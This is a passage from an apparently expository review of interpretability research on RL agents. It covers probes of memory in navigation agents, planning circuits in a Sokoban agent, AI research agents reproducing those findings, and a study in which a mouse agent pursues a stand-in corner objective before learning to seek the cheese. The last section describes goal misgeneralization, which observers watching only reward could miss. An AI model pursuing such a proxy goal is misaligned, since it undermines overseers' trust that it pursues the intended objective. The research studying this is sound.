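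Much of the gain came from skipping detours. The researchers labelled 216 episodes by hand and found that 62% contained at least one loop, with loops averaging 101 steps. Second agents with a trained memory cut out more than twice as much of this wandering as the controls did. They did equally well when walking from the target back to the start, which would be surprising if the memory were only a list of moves.

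Wijmans and colleagues also argue that the memory supports shortcuts through places the first agent never visited. In episodes where the first agent had been inefficient, the second agent's path was on average 0.32 metres, little more than a single step, from the nearest point on the first one's path. The researchers compare this distance with zero, but an agent with an empty memory would also stray from the first agent's path. The evidence that the memory helps the second agent skip the first one's detours is much stronger.

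The second agent learned over billions of training steps how to use the first agent's memory, so it works like a very capable probe. Its success shows that the hidden state contains information useful for finding a route, but the first agent may not have been able to use that information in the same way.

### Reading collisions, maps and positions

A linear probe of the hidden state detected with 98% accuracy whether the agent's last action had caused a collision. A probe using only ten of the state's 3,072 numbers reached 96%. Detecting a collision takes memory of only one step, because the sign of a collision is that the agent tried to move forward and its position barely changed. The researchers compare the accuracy with 50% for random guessing, but always predicting the more common outcome would be a tougher baseline.

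Maps require much longer memory. The researchers trained a decoder to draw the free and blocked areas within 2.5 metres of the agent's path. They scored each map by dividing the overlap between the predicted and true areas by the total area the two cover. The average was 32.5% for trained agents and 12.5% for an untrained network. Some of the knowledge in these maps comes from the decoder, a multi-layer network that had learned what buildings tend to look like. When an agent had walked along one wall, the decoder often drew a second wall parallel to it, as in a corridor.

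Among agents with a depth camera, an untrained network scored higher than a trained one on overlap (42.9% against 40.1%) but lower on another accuracy measure. An agent that can see its surroundings may have less need to store a detailed map.

Other decoders predicted how far and in which direction the agent had moved over the past k steps or would move over the next k. For 100 steps back, the typical error was 1.0 metre, compared with 3.2 metres for decoders given hidden states from unrelated episodes. Places the agent had visited on a detour were harder to decode, which suggests that the agent discards this information.

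Predictions beat the baseline at 10 steps ahead but not at longer ranges. This test is stricter than the one in ForageWorld because the decoder has to predict the movement itself rather than a position. Wijmans and colleagues point out that an agent trained to hurry would not walk into a dead end if it knew it would have to turn back.

All these experiments used fully trained agents, with untrained networks only as controls. The maps emerged at some point during the 2 billion training steps, but the researchers did not measure when, or whether collision detection emerged first.

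### Forty checkpoints with and without an extra task

Nasir and colleagues did track how agents developed during training, using small tasks in XLand-MiniGrid, a fast grid-world environment related to XLand. The agent sees 5 by 5 tiles of a 9 by 9 grid. It must achieve a goal it isn't told, such as holding a certain object. In the harder tasks, it must first create the object by bringing other objects together according to hidden rules. It receives a single reward at the end, which is 1 − 0.9t/243 for success at step t and zero for failure. Success at step 100 therefore earns 0.63.

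The agent's memory is a transformer, which uses stored activity from earlier steps instead of relying on one hidden state. The researchers compared ordinary PPO with a version called STRAT, which also trains the network to describe its situation in a short text. The text gives the agent's position, the goal, the current subgoal, the last action and whether it helped, and what the agent is carrying. Most of the correct descriptions used for training come from the simulator, and the agent never receives the text as input.

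Each run lasted 10 million steps and had 40 checkpoints, one every 250,000 steps, or about 1,000 full-length episodes. For 10 seeds of each version, the researchers froze the network at each checkpoint and recorded both the encoding of the current observation before it reaches the memory and the memory's output, which the policy uses to choose actions.

If a probe can read a variable from the output but not from the encoding, the variable probably came from memory, although the extra layers could also make something in the current view easier to read. Nasir and colleagues planned to compare the two to find out whether the memory part created the differences between STRAT and PPO, but they don't report how the output and encoding compared in their discussion of the results.

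### Charging the probe for its data

Their probes use minimum description length, a method from Voita and Titov's *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020). The method can be pictured as a task for two people, a sender and a receiver, who both have a recording of the network's activity. Only the sender has the labels, such as "target visible" or "target not visible", and has to transmit them in as few bits as possible.

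The first block of labels goes at full price. Both people then train the same probe on that block, and its predictions make the next block cheaper to send. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until the receiver has all the labels. The total cost is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(block i+1)

Here t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, K is the number of possible labels, and pᵢ is the probability that the probe trained on the first i blocks gives to the correct labels in the next block.

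Suppose, with invented numbers, that a probe predicts 1,000 yes-or-no labels and reaches 95% accuracy on two networks, after 20 examples on the first and 500 on the second. Sending each label takes 1 bit until the probe has learned and about 0.29 bits afterwards, so the totals are about 301 and 643 bits. Sending the labels without a probe would take 1,000 bits, so the compression is 3.3 for the first network and 1.6 for the second, even though the final accuracies are identical.

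Voita and Titov found a case in which a probe's accuracy was misleading. They probed a language model's word representations for parts of speech, such as noun or verb, and, as a control, for a tag chosen at random for each word. On the lowest layer, accuracy was higher for the random tags (96.3% against 93.7%) because the probe could memorise them. But the random tags took 302 kilobits to send, while the real ones took only 173.

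Nasir and colleagues started with a block of 0.2% of the data and doubled its size each time. They measured compression against a code that treats all labels as equally likely, which makes scores hard to compare across training. If the target is in view on only 10% of steps, a probe that ignores the network and always gives "visible" a 10% chance achieves a compression of about 2.1. As an agent's behaviour changes during training, the share of steps with the target in view can change too. The score could therefore change even if the network represents the target no better than before.

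### When the information became available

With STRAT, it became easier over training to extract whether the target was in view and which step of the solution the agent had reached (the subgoal phase). With PPO alone, neither became easy to extract within 10 million steps. Nasir and colleagues describe the improvement under STRAT as gradual and don't report when it began.

The researchers also tried versions of STRAT with parts of the description missing. The table shows how easily probes could read target visibility, alongside rewards on two harder tasks where the agent had to create an object and then reach or hold it.

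| What the agent learned to describe | Target visibility | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | Steadily easier to read | Good |
| Everything except the last action | Steadily easier to read | Good |
| Everything except position | Steadily easier to read | Much lower |
| Goal and subgoal only | Not readily available | Poor |
| Nothing (PPO alone) | Not readily available | Poor |

The version without position is the most informative. The target was easy to read from its network, yet the agent earned much less reward, so having the information readily available was not enough for good performance. This comparison is tentative because the probe results and rewards may come from different tasks.

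The researchers don't compare the timing of the probe curves and the reward curves, so we don't know whether the information became available before reward improved. An agent that begins to succeed also encounters new situations, which could affect both curves.

The two variables are also imperfect measures of memory. The description includes the current subgoal, so STRAT trains the network almost directly to represent the phase. Target visibility isn't in the description, but it depends on the current view. Each agent seems to have trained on a single task, so its weights could encode what the target looks like, and the agent would have little to remember within an episode.

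Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, compared the timing more directly by measuring reward and probe results on the same runs. The agent sees a string of 0s and 1s, chooses about half of them, and earns a reward if the final string meets a condition. In one task, the string must be a binary number divisible by 3, so the agent needs to track the remainder.

With five times the usual training, reward on this task rose from 51% to 95% of the best achievable, and the probe's advantage over always guessing the most common remainder rose from 2 to 34 percentage points. When the string instead had to contain an even number of 1s, both measures stayed flat, and the agent did no better than random play.

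The probe advantage can also be large when the agent's reward is low. When the string had to end in 1000, Allchin found a probe advantage of 62 points, although the agent earned only 41% of the best achievable reward.

### Capacity, storage and use

An agent can fail a memory task because its network can't hold the information, because the network hasn't stored it, or because the agent doesn't act on it.

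Researchers can test whether an agent's network has the capacity to track a hidden state by training the same kind of network on the correct answers instead of reward. Allchin did this with a GRU, which learned to report the state perfectly, even on strings four times longer than those in training. So when agents with this network failed to learn the state from reward, it wasn't for lack of capacity.

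An agent's design can also limit its memory. Nasir and colleagues write that their agent can look back over the whole episode, but their table of settings lists 81 stored steps per layer. If the table is right, the one-layer networks they used for a third of the tasks could not look back to the start of a 243-step episode.

Probes are the natural test for stored information, provided researchers also run them on an untrained network. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, 2026) shows why, using a task much like the T-shaped corridor with the lamp. The agent passes an object near the start and later must choose the matching arm at a junction. With ordinary training, GRU and LSTM agents did no better than chance in any of 10 seeds. Yet probes of their hidden states identified the object with scores of 0.93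 and 0.88, where guessing would score 0.5.

Untrained networks scored between 0.94 and 1.00 on the same test. Any sufficiently rich recurrent network may carry a trace of the object down the corridor, so the agents only had to learn to use it. All 10 seeds of both networks did so once the researchers added a reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. In a different task, the same reward raised one network's success from 17% to 62%, while its probe score rose by only 0.016. The probe results come from two seeds per condition, but the gap between storage and use is large.

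Researchers need an intervention to test whether information guides an agent's actions, such as limiting how much history the blind agents can use. Records like the memory-read logs from Capture the Flag are not enough. Limiting the history shows that older observations matter, but not which facts about them the agents use.

*Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade* offers a finer measure, recall density, which estimates how much a small change to each past observation would alter the agent's present action or its estimate of future return. In its experiments, return estimates depended on old observations even in games where the current screen showed everything relevant, so past information can influence an agent without being useful.

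Editing the hidden state can test whether an agent uses a specific piece of information. Allchin changed the hidden activity so that a probe would decode a different state, then checked whether the agent switched to the action that suited that state. In seven agents trained on an extra state-prediction task, the edits produced the expected action in 32% to 68% of cases, compared with 0% to 21% for random edits of the same size. Agents trained on reward alone were less consistent. In a task where the string had to end in 101, the edits worked better than random ones in three seeds and no better in the other two.

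## Sokoban: when an agent begins to plan

The best evidence that a model-free agent can plan also comes from editing a hidden state to see whether behaviour changes to match. The agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Bush and colleagues read plans from its hidden state, changed them, and measured when they appeared in training. Smooth movement alone could explain why the foraging agents' positions were predictable, but the Sokoban results are much harder to explain without something like a plan.

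### A small puzzle with permanent mistakes

Each level is an 8-by-8 grid with walls, four boxes and four targets. The agent pushes a box by walking into it, provided the square beyond the box is free, but it can't pull one. A box in a corner therefore stays there for the rest of the episode, and if that corner isn't a target, the agent can no longer solve the level.

The agent loses 0.01 per step, gains 1 for pushing a box onto a target, loses 1 for pushing it off again, and gains 10 for completing the level. These rewards can conflict. Suppose a box stands next to a target at the mouth of a corridor, and another box and target lie at the far end. Pushing the near box onto its target earns 1 immediately but blocks the corridor, so the agent can't earn the 10. Bush and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.97, which makes a bonus of 10 worth about 4 when it arrives 30 steps later. Since 4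 is more than 1, training favours an agent that leaves the corridor open.

Such an agent doesn't need to plan, since a learned rule against blocking corridors would have the same effect. The 900,000 training levels make memorising solutions impractical, but the agent could still learn rules like this.

Sokoban is a controlled test rather than an open-ended world. The agent sees the whole board at every step, nothing happens by chance, and every level has the same goal. These limits let an experimenter build a level with exactly two routes and check which one the agent plans to take. With the whole board visible, the agent doesn't need to remember past observations, so any useful information it carries between steps is mostly partly finished computation about how to solve the level.

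### Three layers and three ticks

Guez and colleagues introduced the network, called a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), in 2019. The version that Bush and colleagues studied has three recurrent layers. Each layer's hidden state has the same layout as the board and includes a cell state, which holds 32 numbers for every square. A layer updates a square's numbers by combining information from that square and its immediate neighbours, using the same weights everywhere on the board. A shortcut also passes a summary of the whole board to every square.

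Before each move, the network runs through its three layers three times, for a total of nine layer updates. Each run is called a tick, and the top layer's output feeds into the bottom layer at the next tick. The architecture gives the network a board-shaped workspace and time to compute, but no built-in game simulator or search procedure.

After Bush and colleagues trained the agent for 250 million transitions, or steps of experience, it solved 97.3% of unseen levels of the type it had trained on. Guez and colleagues had already found that DRC agents solve more levels when forced to stand still for a few steps at the start. Waiting leaves the board unchanged, so the agent gains only extra ticks of computation. Passing this thinking-time test doesn't by itself establish planning.

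### Reading a plan square by square

Bush and colleagues guessed that an agent planning on a grid would store its plan on the grid. They defined two labels for each square:

- **Agent approach direction** is the direction of the agent's next step onto the square.
- **Box push direction** is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square.

Each label is up, down, left, right or "never". The labels depend on what the agent goes on to do, so the researchers can fill them in only after the episode ends. A probe that predicts them at the first step is therefore predicting the agent's later actions.

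The main probes are "1×1", meaning that the probe for a square uses only the 32 numbers at that square in one layer. It scores each of the five answers as w_k · g, where g is the list of 32 numbers and w_k is a list of weights for answer k. The probe has 160 weights, far too few to solve the puzzle. A baseline probe uses the raw observation of the same square, such as whether it holds a wall or a box.

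Accuracy would be a poor measure here, because the agent never pushes a box off about nine squares in ten. The researchers instead calculated an F1 score for each answer,

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

and averaged the five scores. Precision is the share of the probe's "left" answers that are right, for example, and recall is the share of true "left" squares that it finds. A probe that always answered "never" would score only about 0.19 on this average, called macro F1.

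| Label and source | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent approach, from the network | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Box push, from the network | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.87 |

The baseline scored 0.23 for the agent's steps and 0.25 for box pushes. An untrained DRC would have been a stricter control. When the researchers gave the probes a 3×3 patch of squares, the baseline scores roughly doubled, but the second-layer scores rose by only 0.03 for the agent's steps and 0.01 for box pushes, so most of the information about a square's future is stored at that square.

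The researchers also tested whether the agent stores its plan as a list of the actions it will take in one step, two steps and so on. Probes for these actions used the entire layer and had 64 times as many weights, but they beat their baseline by only a small margin. The agent seems instead to store its plan as a map of arrows. This map usually links each box to a target, but it doesn't directly show which box the agent will push first.

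Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, 2024) trained their own DRC agent and measured how far ahead the map extends. On hard levels, their probe correctly predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance. The median solution to a training level is 30 steps long, so 50 steps is enough to cover many solutions in full.

### Plans that improve while the agent waits

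Bush and colleagues watched plans form by making the agent stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes. The agent runs three ticks of computation per step, so this gave it 15 extra ticks. The researchers read the plan after each tick and found that it became steadily more accurate in all three layers.

"Accurate" here means that the plan matched what the agent later did. A bad plan that the agent carried out would also score well, so the rising score could partly reflect the agent following its plans more closely, whether or not they were good. The extra levels the agent solves after waiting are better evidence that the plans themselves improve.

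A more specific test used levels like the corridor example. The agent starts next to the tempting box and fails if it pushes that box straight onto the target. If the agent works backwards from the far end of the corridor, it should need more time when the corridor is longer. With a corridor of length 2, it solved at least half of the levels without waiting. To solve at least half, it needed two waiting steps at length 10 and three at length 14. A fixed rule against blocking corridors would not obviously take longer to apply to a longer corridor.

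The maps also show the agent changing its plans in ways that suggest it evaluates them. In one level, it first planned to push a box down a short corridor, which would have cut the agent off from another box, then switched to a longer route. In other levels, it planned to push two boxes to the same target before redirecting one of them. When a new wall blocked a planned route partway through an episode, the agent found another route. It adapted less reliably when a wall was removed to open a shortcut, which it sometimes ignored.

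Bush and colleagues conclude that the agent searches forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, extending several routes at once. However, their examples come from levels they designed by hand, and they chose which examples to show. The examples show that the agent can revise a plan in these ways, but not how often it does so in ordinary play.

### Changing the plan

To test whether the plans guide behaviour, Bush and colleagues added a probe's weights directly to the cell state:

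g′ = g + w_k

Adding the weights for "left" at one square makes the hidden state look more like one in which the agent will step left onto that square. If the agent uses the map, its moves should change to match.

The researchers built 200 levels in which the agent could take a short or a long route to the boxes, and another 200 in which it could push one box along a short or a long route. The agent normally takes the short route. At every step, they added the "never" weights along the whole short route. They also added the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route until the agent had moved there. They counted an intervention as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they repeated the procedure with random weights of similar size.

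| Success rate | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random probe | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random probe | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random controls succeed surprisingly often, and their results vary widely between the five sets of random weights. Disturbing every square along the short route may sometimes be enough to make the agent avoid it, regardless of what the disturbance represents. The first-layer result for boxes is therefore the least convincing. The third-layer result is very strong because random weights almost never worked there.

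Bush and colleagues also used interventions to improve the agent's play, which random disruption is less likely to do. They made 200 more levels, each with a corridor that the agent must not block. The agent solved none of them without extra time to compute. When the researchers added arrows for entering the corridor, for pushing the tempting box aside, or for both, the agent solved many of these levels without the extra time, although success depended on which layer they edited. The edits had much the same effect as giving the agent more time to compute.

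Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder test on standard levels. In about 24,000 cases, they edited the planned direction of a single move and checked whether the agent's action changed to match. Edits to box pushes worked 49% of the time, or 82.5% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked. Edits to the agent's own steps worked 7% and 21% of the time by the same two measures.

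This seems to contradict Bush and colleagues, who found the agent's route easier to change than a box's. But they blocked an entire route in a simple level, while Taufeeque and colleagues changed one arrow in a hard level, where the plan for the boxes may largely determine where the agent has to walk. The agent also tended to resist edits that would have pushed a box into an obvious dead end, and it often returned to a better plan when the edits stopped. This could mean that the agent evaluates its plans, although the researchers suggest that conflicting information left at other squares may also explain it.

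### When the plans appeared

To find out when the agent began to plan, Bush and colleagues used their 50 checkpoints from the first 50 million of the 250 million training transitions. They trained new probes for each checkpoint because the labels describe the agent's future behaviour, which differs between checkpoints. They also ran the thinking-time test on each checkpoint, using 1,000 medium-difficulty levels and five waiting steps.

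This gave two measurements per checkpoint, the probe's macro F1 and the number of extra levels the agent solved after waiting. The two correlate strongly in all three layers. The agent gained little from waiting at checkpoints where its plans were poorly formed, and began to benefit reliably only once they were reasonably well developed.

A second comparison, in the appendices, addresses the researchers' question more directly. For each checkpoint, they measured how much the agent's plan improved between the first and fifteenth ticks of waiting. Checkpoints whose plans improved more also solved more extra levels, as one would expect if waiting helps by giving the agent time to improve its plan.

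According to the appendices, the plan representations emerged largely "at the start of training" and the ability to refine plans "early on". Probe scores were somewhat lower at 50 million transitions than at the end of training, so the representations improved a little more over the remaining four fifths of the run. The researchers set no threshold for onset, and their evidence places it only somewhere in the first 50 million transitions.

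Taufeeque and colleagues found something similar in a much longer run of 2 billion steps. They measured a "planning effect", the success rate with eight waiting steps minus the success rate with none, and most of it appeared within the first 70 million steps. That is 3.5% of their run, whereas the 50 million steps in the earlier work were 20% of its run. The results are much closer in steps than as fractions of training, so "early" or "a fifth of the way through" can mislead if the length of the run isn't given.

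After 70 million steps, the planning effect grew slightly until about 200 million, then levelled off on hard levels and slowly declined on medium ones. Meanwhile, the success rate on medium levels without waiting kept rising, from 47.9% at 100 million steps to 76.6% at 2 billion. The agent got much better at the game after most of the planning effect had appeared, so using the largest performance gains to date planning could easily put it too late.

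The agent may still be planning despite the decline on medium levels. An agent gains nothing from waiting if it completes its plan before the first move, and it gains less if it already takes extra time when it needs it. The thinking-time test is therefore better for detecting when an agent starts to use extra time than for measuring how much it plans later in training.

### What the correlation can't settle

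The match across checkpoints is evidence for planning because the results could have contradicted that hypothesis. If waiting had helped the agent long before the probes could read any plan, these representations could not have explained the benefit. Clear plans that appeared long before waiting helped might have been forecasts the agent did not use.

But many things improve early in training, and any two of them will correlate across checkpoints. As a made-up example, suppose the probe score rises from 0.3 to 0.8 over the first 10 million transitions and then stays flat, and the agent's skill at walking around walls follows the same course. Most of the 50 points would cluster at the top right of the plot, with the rest forming a trail up to them. The correlation would be very high even if neither change affected the other.

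The probe score can also rise because the agent's behaviour becomes more consistent and so easier to predict, which has little to do with planning. Early in training the agent behaves erratically, and even a perfect reading of its hidden state would not be enough to predict its moves far in advance. Running the baseline probe at every checkpoint would show how much of the rise comes from this change in consistency.

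The count of extra levels may also be misleading. The appendices describe it as the number of levels that the agent fails normally but solves after waiting. If that is the whole calculation, it leaves out levels that the agent solves normally but fails after waiting, so an erratic agent could appear to benefit just because waiting changed what it did. Taufeeque and colleagues avoid this by subtracting one success rate from the other. They found at least one level that their agent solved with up to 16 waiting steps but failed with 32.

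The 50 checkpoints also come from a single run, so they are much weaker evidence than 50 independent agents would be. Several runs would show whether agents that develop plans later also begin to benefit from waiting later. Within one run, researchers could compare the changes between successive checkpoints,

Δx_i = x_i − x_{i−1} and Δy_i = y_i − y_{i−1}

where x is the probe score and y is the benefit from waiting. If the two tend to jump at the same checkpoints, a shared upward trend is a less likely explanation. The most direct test would be to repeat the interventions at each checkpoint and find when changing the plan first changes the agent's route. Bush and colleagues changed routes only in fully trained agents, so their evidence that plans guide behaviour is much stronger for the end of training than for its first 50 million transitions.

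A researcher who used only the thinking-time test would probably miss planning in two other networks. Bush and colleagues trained a DRC agent with one layer and nine ticks, and could read and change its plans, but waiting helped it solve only 0.8% more medium levels. They also found preliminary evidence that a network with no recurrence builds plans from layer to layer within a single step. Waiting can't help this network, because it starts afresh at every step and repeats the same calculation.

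### Pacing to gain time

Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that their agent sometimes walks in a loop and returns to where it started without touching a box. Each step in their version of the game carries a 0.1-point penalty, so a four-step loop loses 0.4 points. Ignoring discounting, the loop is worthwhile if the extra ticks of computation raise the chance of earning the 10-point completion bonus by more than four percentage points.

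Most loops begin in the first five steps of a level, when the plan is least developed and a bad push can do the most damage. On hard levels, the plan at the start of a loop had an F1 score of 51%, compared with 68% at similar times when the agent was not looping. Plans then improved by 0.96 percentage points per step during loops and 0.60 otherwise. Part of this difference could be because a poor plan has more room to improve.

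The interventions are more persuasive. Forcing the agent to wait six steps at the start of a level removed about 75% of the early loops. The researchers also replaced individual loops with the same number of waiting steps. In at least 60% of levels, the agent then followed the same path as before for at least 30 steps. In those levels, the agent seems to have needed only the extra time that the loops gave it.

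To find out how the reward affects pacing, they trained further agents for 800 million steps with an added option to stand still. The penalty for a move was always 0.1, while the penalty for standing still was between 0.05 and 0.1. As the penalty for standing still decreased, the agents waited more and walked in loops less, and the total time spent on both stayed roughly constant. This is what one would expect if training had taught the agents to gain time at the smallest penalty. However, the share of levels they solved also fell from about 70% to 60%, which complicates the comparison.

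The network may have no representation of the purpose of its pacing, although the researchers call the pacing "purposeful". A probe for whether the agent was currently in a loop reached an F1 score of only 31%, against 13% for always answering yes. Training could have favoured moving away from the boxes whenever the plan is incomplete. The experiments show that the reward shapes pacing, but not when the agent started pacing. Counting loops at each checkpoint would show this, and also whether the agent began to pace more as forced waiting became less useful on medium levels.

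### How the network builds a plan

Probes can show that a plan exists without explaining how the network produces it. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) looked for the mechanism in the weights of the same trained DRC. The network has 96 channels, 32 per layer, and each channel holds one number for every square. Many channels have a simple meaning. For example, a high number at a square in a "box right" channel means that the agent will push a box right from there.

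Of the 96 channels, 59 were classified as path channels, which together hold the routes of the boxes and the agent. Short-term channels hold moves due within about ten steps, and long-term channels hold later ones. This partly solves the problem of ordering moves when two boxes pass through the same square in different directions. The later move stays in a long-term channel until the earlier one is over, then transfers to a short-term channel.

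To test whether these channels carry the plan forward in time, the researchers erased the channels' stored values from the previous step and let the network recompute them from the current observation. This cut the success rate by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels in the same way cut it by 10.5%, while erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels cut it by 41.3%, so the number of channels alone doesn't explain the difference.

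The network builds routes with small patterns of weights called plan extension kernels. Suppose a box is in column 2 of an empty row and a target is in column 6. The network first activates "box right" at the box and in column 5, next to the target. A forward kernel then copies the activity to the right from column 2, one square at a time, while a backward kernel copies it to the left from column 5. When the two segments meet, the row contains a complete route. Other kernels connect different directions so that routes can turn, but they are weaker, which makes the network favour straight lines.

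These kernels reflect the fact that a box pushed right moves one square to the right. In this sense, the network has learned part of a model of its environment, although it was trained without one.

Backtracking uses the same kernels. If a wall blocks column 4, the network puts a negative number there. The backward kernel carries the negative value towards the box, cancelling the route step by step until an alternative can replace it. When two routes lead from the same square, their channels suppress each other and the stronger one stays active. In a level with two equally good routes, both stayed active after the researchers removed the connections that cause this suppression.

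This mechanism is evidence that the agent meets two of the three conditions for planning. It forms routes made of future moves, and changing those routes changes what it does. It is less clear whether the agent meets the third condition, evaluating routes by predicting their consequences. It extends routes according to how boxes move and cancels those that hit obstacles, which is a limited kind of evaluation. But the activity in the path channels doesn't measure a route's length. The network tends to choose shorter routes because they connect a box to a target sooner.

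In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the agent does not search in the stricter sense of generating several plans, estimating the value of each and choosing the best. They couldn't find a separate value for each plan. Their later work shows competition between routes, and they liken the strength of a route's activity to an estimate of its value, although that strength doesn't track the reward closely. "Planning" is a fair description of what the agent does under the definition Bush and colleagues use. Whether it also searches depends on how much evaluation the word "search" requires.

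Taufeeque and colleagues found the same kinds of kernels and competition in four other networks they had trained independently, so the mechanism isn't specific to one training seed. They studied only finished networks, but their work suggests a better way to tell when planning emerges. The kernels are part of the weights, so researchers could measure them at each checkpoint without running the agent. Unlike a probe score, this measurement would not rise just because the agent's behaviour had become more predictable.

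### AI agents investigate the same question

Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, asked teams of AI agents in October 2026 whether model-free agents form internal plans. The teams worked in Station, a simulated research community where agents choose their own projects, run experiments and read each other's papers. Each team had six agents, based on Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The teams received Sokoban and a trained agent, but had no access to the web.

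Before the runs, Du and Chung divided the findings of Bush and colleagues into 11 parts. Over three runs, the teams recovered an average of 8.33 parts (75.8%). They did best at using probes to find representations of future moves, and less well at explaining how plans form and at changing those plans. They did not discover that the agent plans from both ends. Two other automated research systems recovered between 6% and 19% of the findings, partly because they chose unsuitable things to probe for at the start.

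Recovery depended heavily on two features of Station. A supervising agent held the others to their chosen projects for a minimum time, and the system periodically prompted each agent to reconsider whether its work was important. Without both, recovery fell to 57.9%, with a pronounced drop in the intervention findings, which require an agent to build on a successful probe rather than move on to another.

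The models may have learned about the original paper during training, since it appeared in 2025. But recall doesn't explain the results well, because the teams missed bidirectional search, which the paper's abstract mentions, and the other systems recovered far less despite using some of the same models.

The result modestly supports the original findings. Teams that started without them often arrived at similar representations, but the score measures agreement with Bush and colleagues, so it can't show where they were wrong. Stephen Chung is also an author of both papers. Because the teams received only one trained checkpoint, they could investigate whether and how the agent plans, but not when in training it began planning.

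## Cheese in the corner: an objective that changes in stages

Training can change an agent's objective as well as its abilities. Such a change would be hard to see in Sokoban, where every level has the same goal. In a study published in January 2026 and later revised, Elliott and colleagues used a simpler game, in which a mouse earns a reward for reaching a piece of cheese. The cheese is in the top-left corner far more often than in any other square. During training, the mouse first learned to head for the corner, and only later learned to head for the cheese. The researchers also developed a theory of why learning might proceed in this order.

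### The game

The mouse moves one square at a time on an 11-by-11 grid of open squares surrounded by a wall. Reaching the cheese earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode, which also ends if time runs out. With a discount factor γ, reaching the cheese on step T is worth γ^(T−1).

The game puts the cheese in a random square in a fraction α of episodes and in the corner in the rest. The main runs in the revised paper used α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98. With this α, the cheese was in the corner in about 40% of episodes and in each other square in about 0.5%.

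The network's only inputs are the whole grid and its own previous action, and it has no recurrent hidden state. The researchers trained it with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, on 9,600 games in parallel. A run of 5 billion steps consists of about 8,100 updates and takes roughly three hours on one graphics processor.

There are only 14,520 possible arrangements of mouse and cheese, so the researchers could calculate a policy's expected return R exactly instead of estimating it from sample games. They report the regret,

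G = R_max − R

where R_max is the best achievable expected return. A drop in regret on their plots is therefore a real change in the policy and not luck in the test games.

### From drifting to the corner to the cheese

The mouse starts with random moves and quickly settles into the first of several recognisable strategies. The table shows how often a mouse that followed each strategy perfectly would reach the cheese when α = 0.6. These rates follow from the layout of the game.

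| Strategy | What the mouse does | Episodes in which it reaches the cheese |
|---|---|---|
| Drifting | Moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is | 45% |
| Corner, ignoring the cheese | Takes a shortest path to the corner | 45% |
| Corner, via the cheese | Takes a shortest path to the corner, and one through the cheese if there is one | 58% |
| Cheese | Takes a shortest path to the cheese | 100% |

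Any mouse that ends up in the corner succeeds in the 40% of episodes where the cheese is always there. In the other 60%, it passes through an average of 10 of the 120 squares where the cheese could be, which adds 5 percentage points to its overall success rate. A mouse that makes small detours for the cheese does better, because the cheese lies on some shortest path to the corner in 29% of those episodes.

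To label the stages automatically, Elliott and colleagues represented each policy as a list of the probabilities of the four moves in every arrangement. They measured its distance from the nearest policy that follows a given strategy perfectly. If that distance was less than 0.15 of the largest possible distance, they counted the mouse as being in that strategy's stage. Moderate changes to this cutoff shift some of the stages' dates but not their order.

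The researchers trained 25 agents from different random seeds with the main settings. In 23 of them, they detected the mouse first drifting, then going to the corner via the cheese, then going to the cheese. The mouse kept each strategy for a long time and switched between them fairly quickly. A few runs also had an intermediate stage in which the mouse had learned to go down for the cheese but still never went right, or the reverse.

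### A stand-in objective

With γ = 0.98, a mouse that walks to the corner via the cheese earns an average return of about 0.49, and a perfect mouse earns about 0.86. The corner is therefore a stand-in objective that yields more than half of the available return. While learning was stalled, the mouse reliably went to the corner. Someone who saw only the reward curve would notice the stall, but might conclude that the mouse was looking for the cheese and often failing to find it.

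A drifting mouse may not have an objective, since it behaves the same way whatever it sees. Even walking directly to the corner requires little more than a habit of going up and left, because the corner never moves and nothing blocks the path.

The original version of the game gives better evidence that agents can pursue a corner. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, the mouse has to find its way around maze walls, so a fixed habit would not take it far. After ordinary training, it tended to go to the corner when the cheese was elsewhere, unless the cheese had been away from the corner in about 10% of the training levels. In a variant where the cheese usually sat on a dish, separating the two in 1% of levels was enough to teach the mouse to prefer the cheese. In the corner mazes, 1% was also enough for training methods that repeatedly returned to levels where the mouse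 had high regret.

Those results describe agents at the end of training. Elliott and colleagues put the cheese away from the corner in far more than 10% of episodes, and their mice usually ended up seeking it. But the mice first spent a long period seeking the corner, so their objective depended on when training stopped. In one run from the January version, stopping after 2,000 updates would have left a mouse that walked to the corner and collected the cheese only when it was on the way.

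*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests objectives by putting agents in new environments with two objects and counting how often they choose each one. It models an agent's goals as a few underlying quantities that change predictably during training, an idea from theories of how animals learn associations. A similar test for the mouse would start it between the corner and the cheese and record which one it moves toward first.

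### How the corner share and the discount change the stages

The full sequence of stages appears only when α is between 0 and 1. At α = 0, the cheese is always in the corner, and the mouse gains nothing by learning more than the way there. The corner stages do not appear at α = 1, because the cheese is equally likely to be anywhere and the mouse gains nothing by favouring the corner.

A drifting mouse reaches the cheese as often as one that ignores the cheese and walks straight to the corner. The direct mouse earns more only by arriving sooner, so the discount factor determines how much more it earns. Suppose the cheese is in the corner and the mouse starts at the other end of the top row, 10 squares away. A drifting mouse wastes half its moves pushing against the upper wall and needs 20 steps on average. With γ = 0.97, the drifting mouse earns about 0.57 and the direct mouse earns 0.76.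 With γ = 0.99, they earn 0.83 and 0.91, so the advantage of walking straight there is less than half as large.

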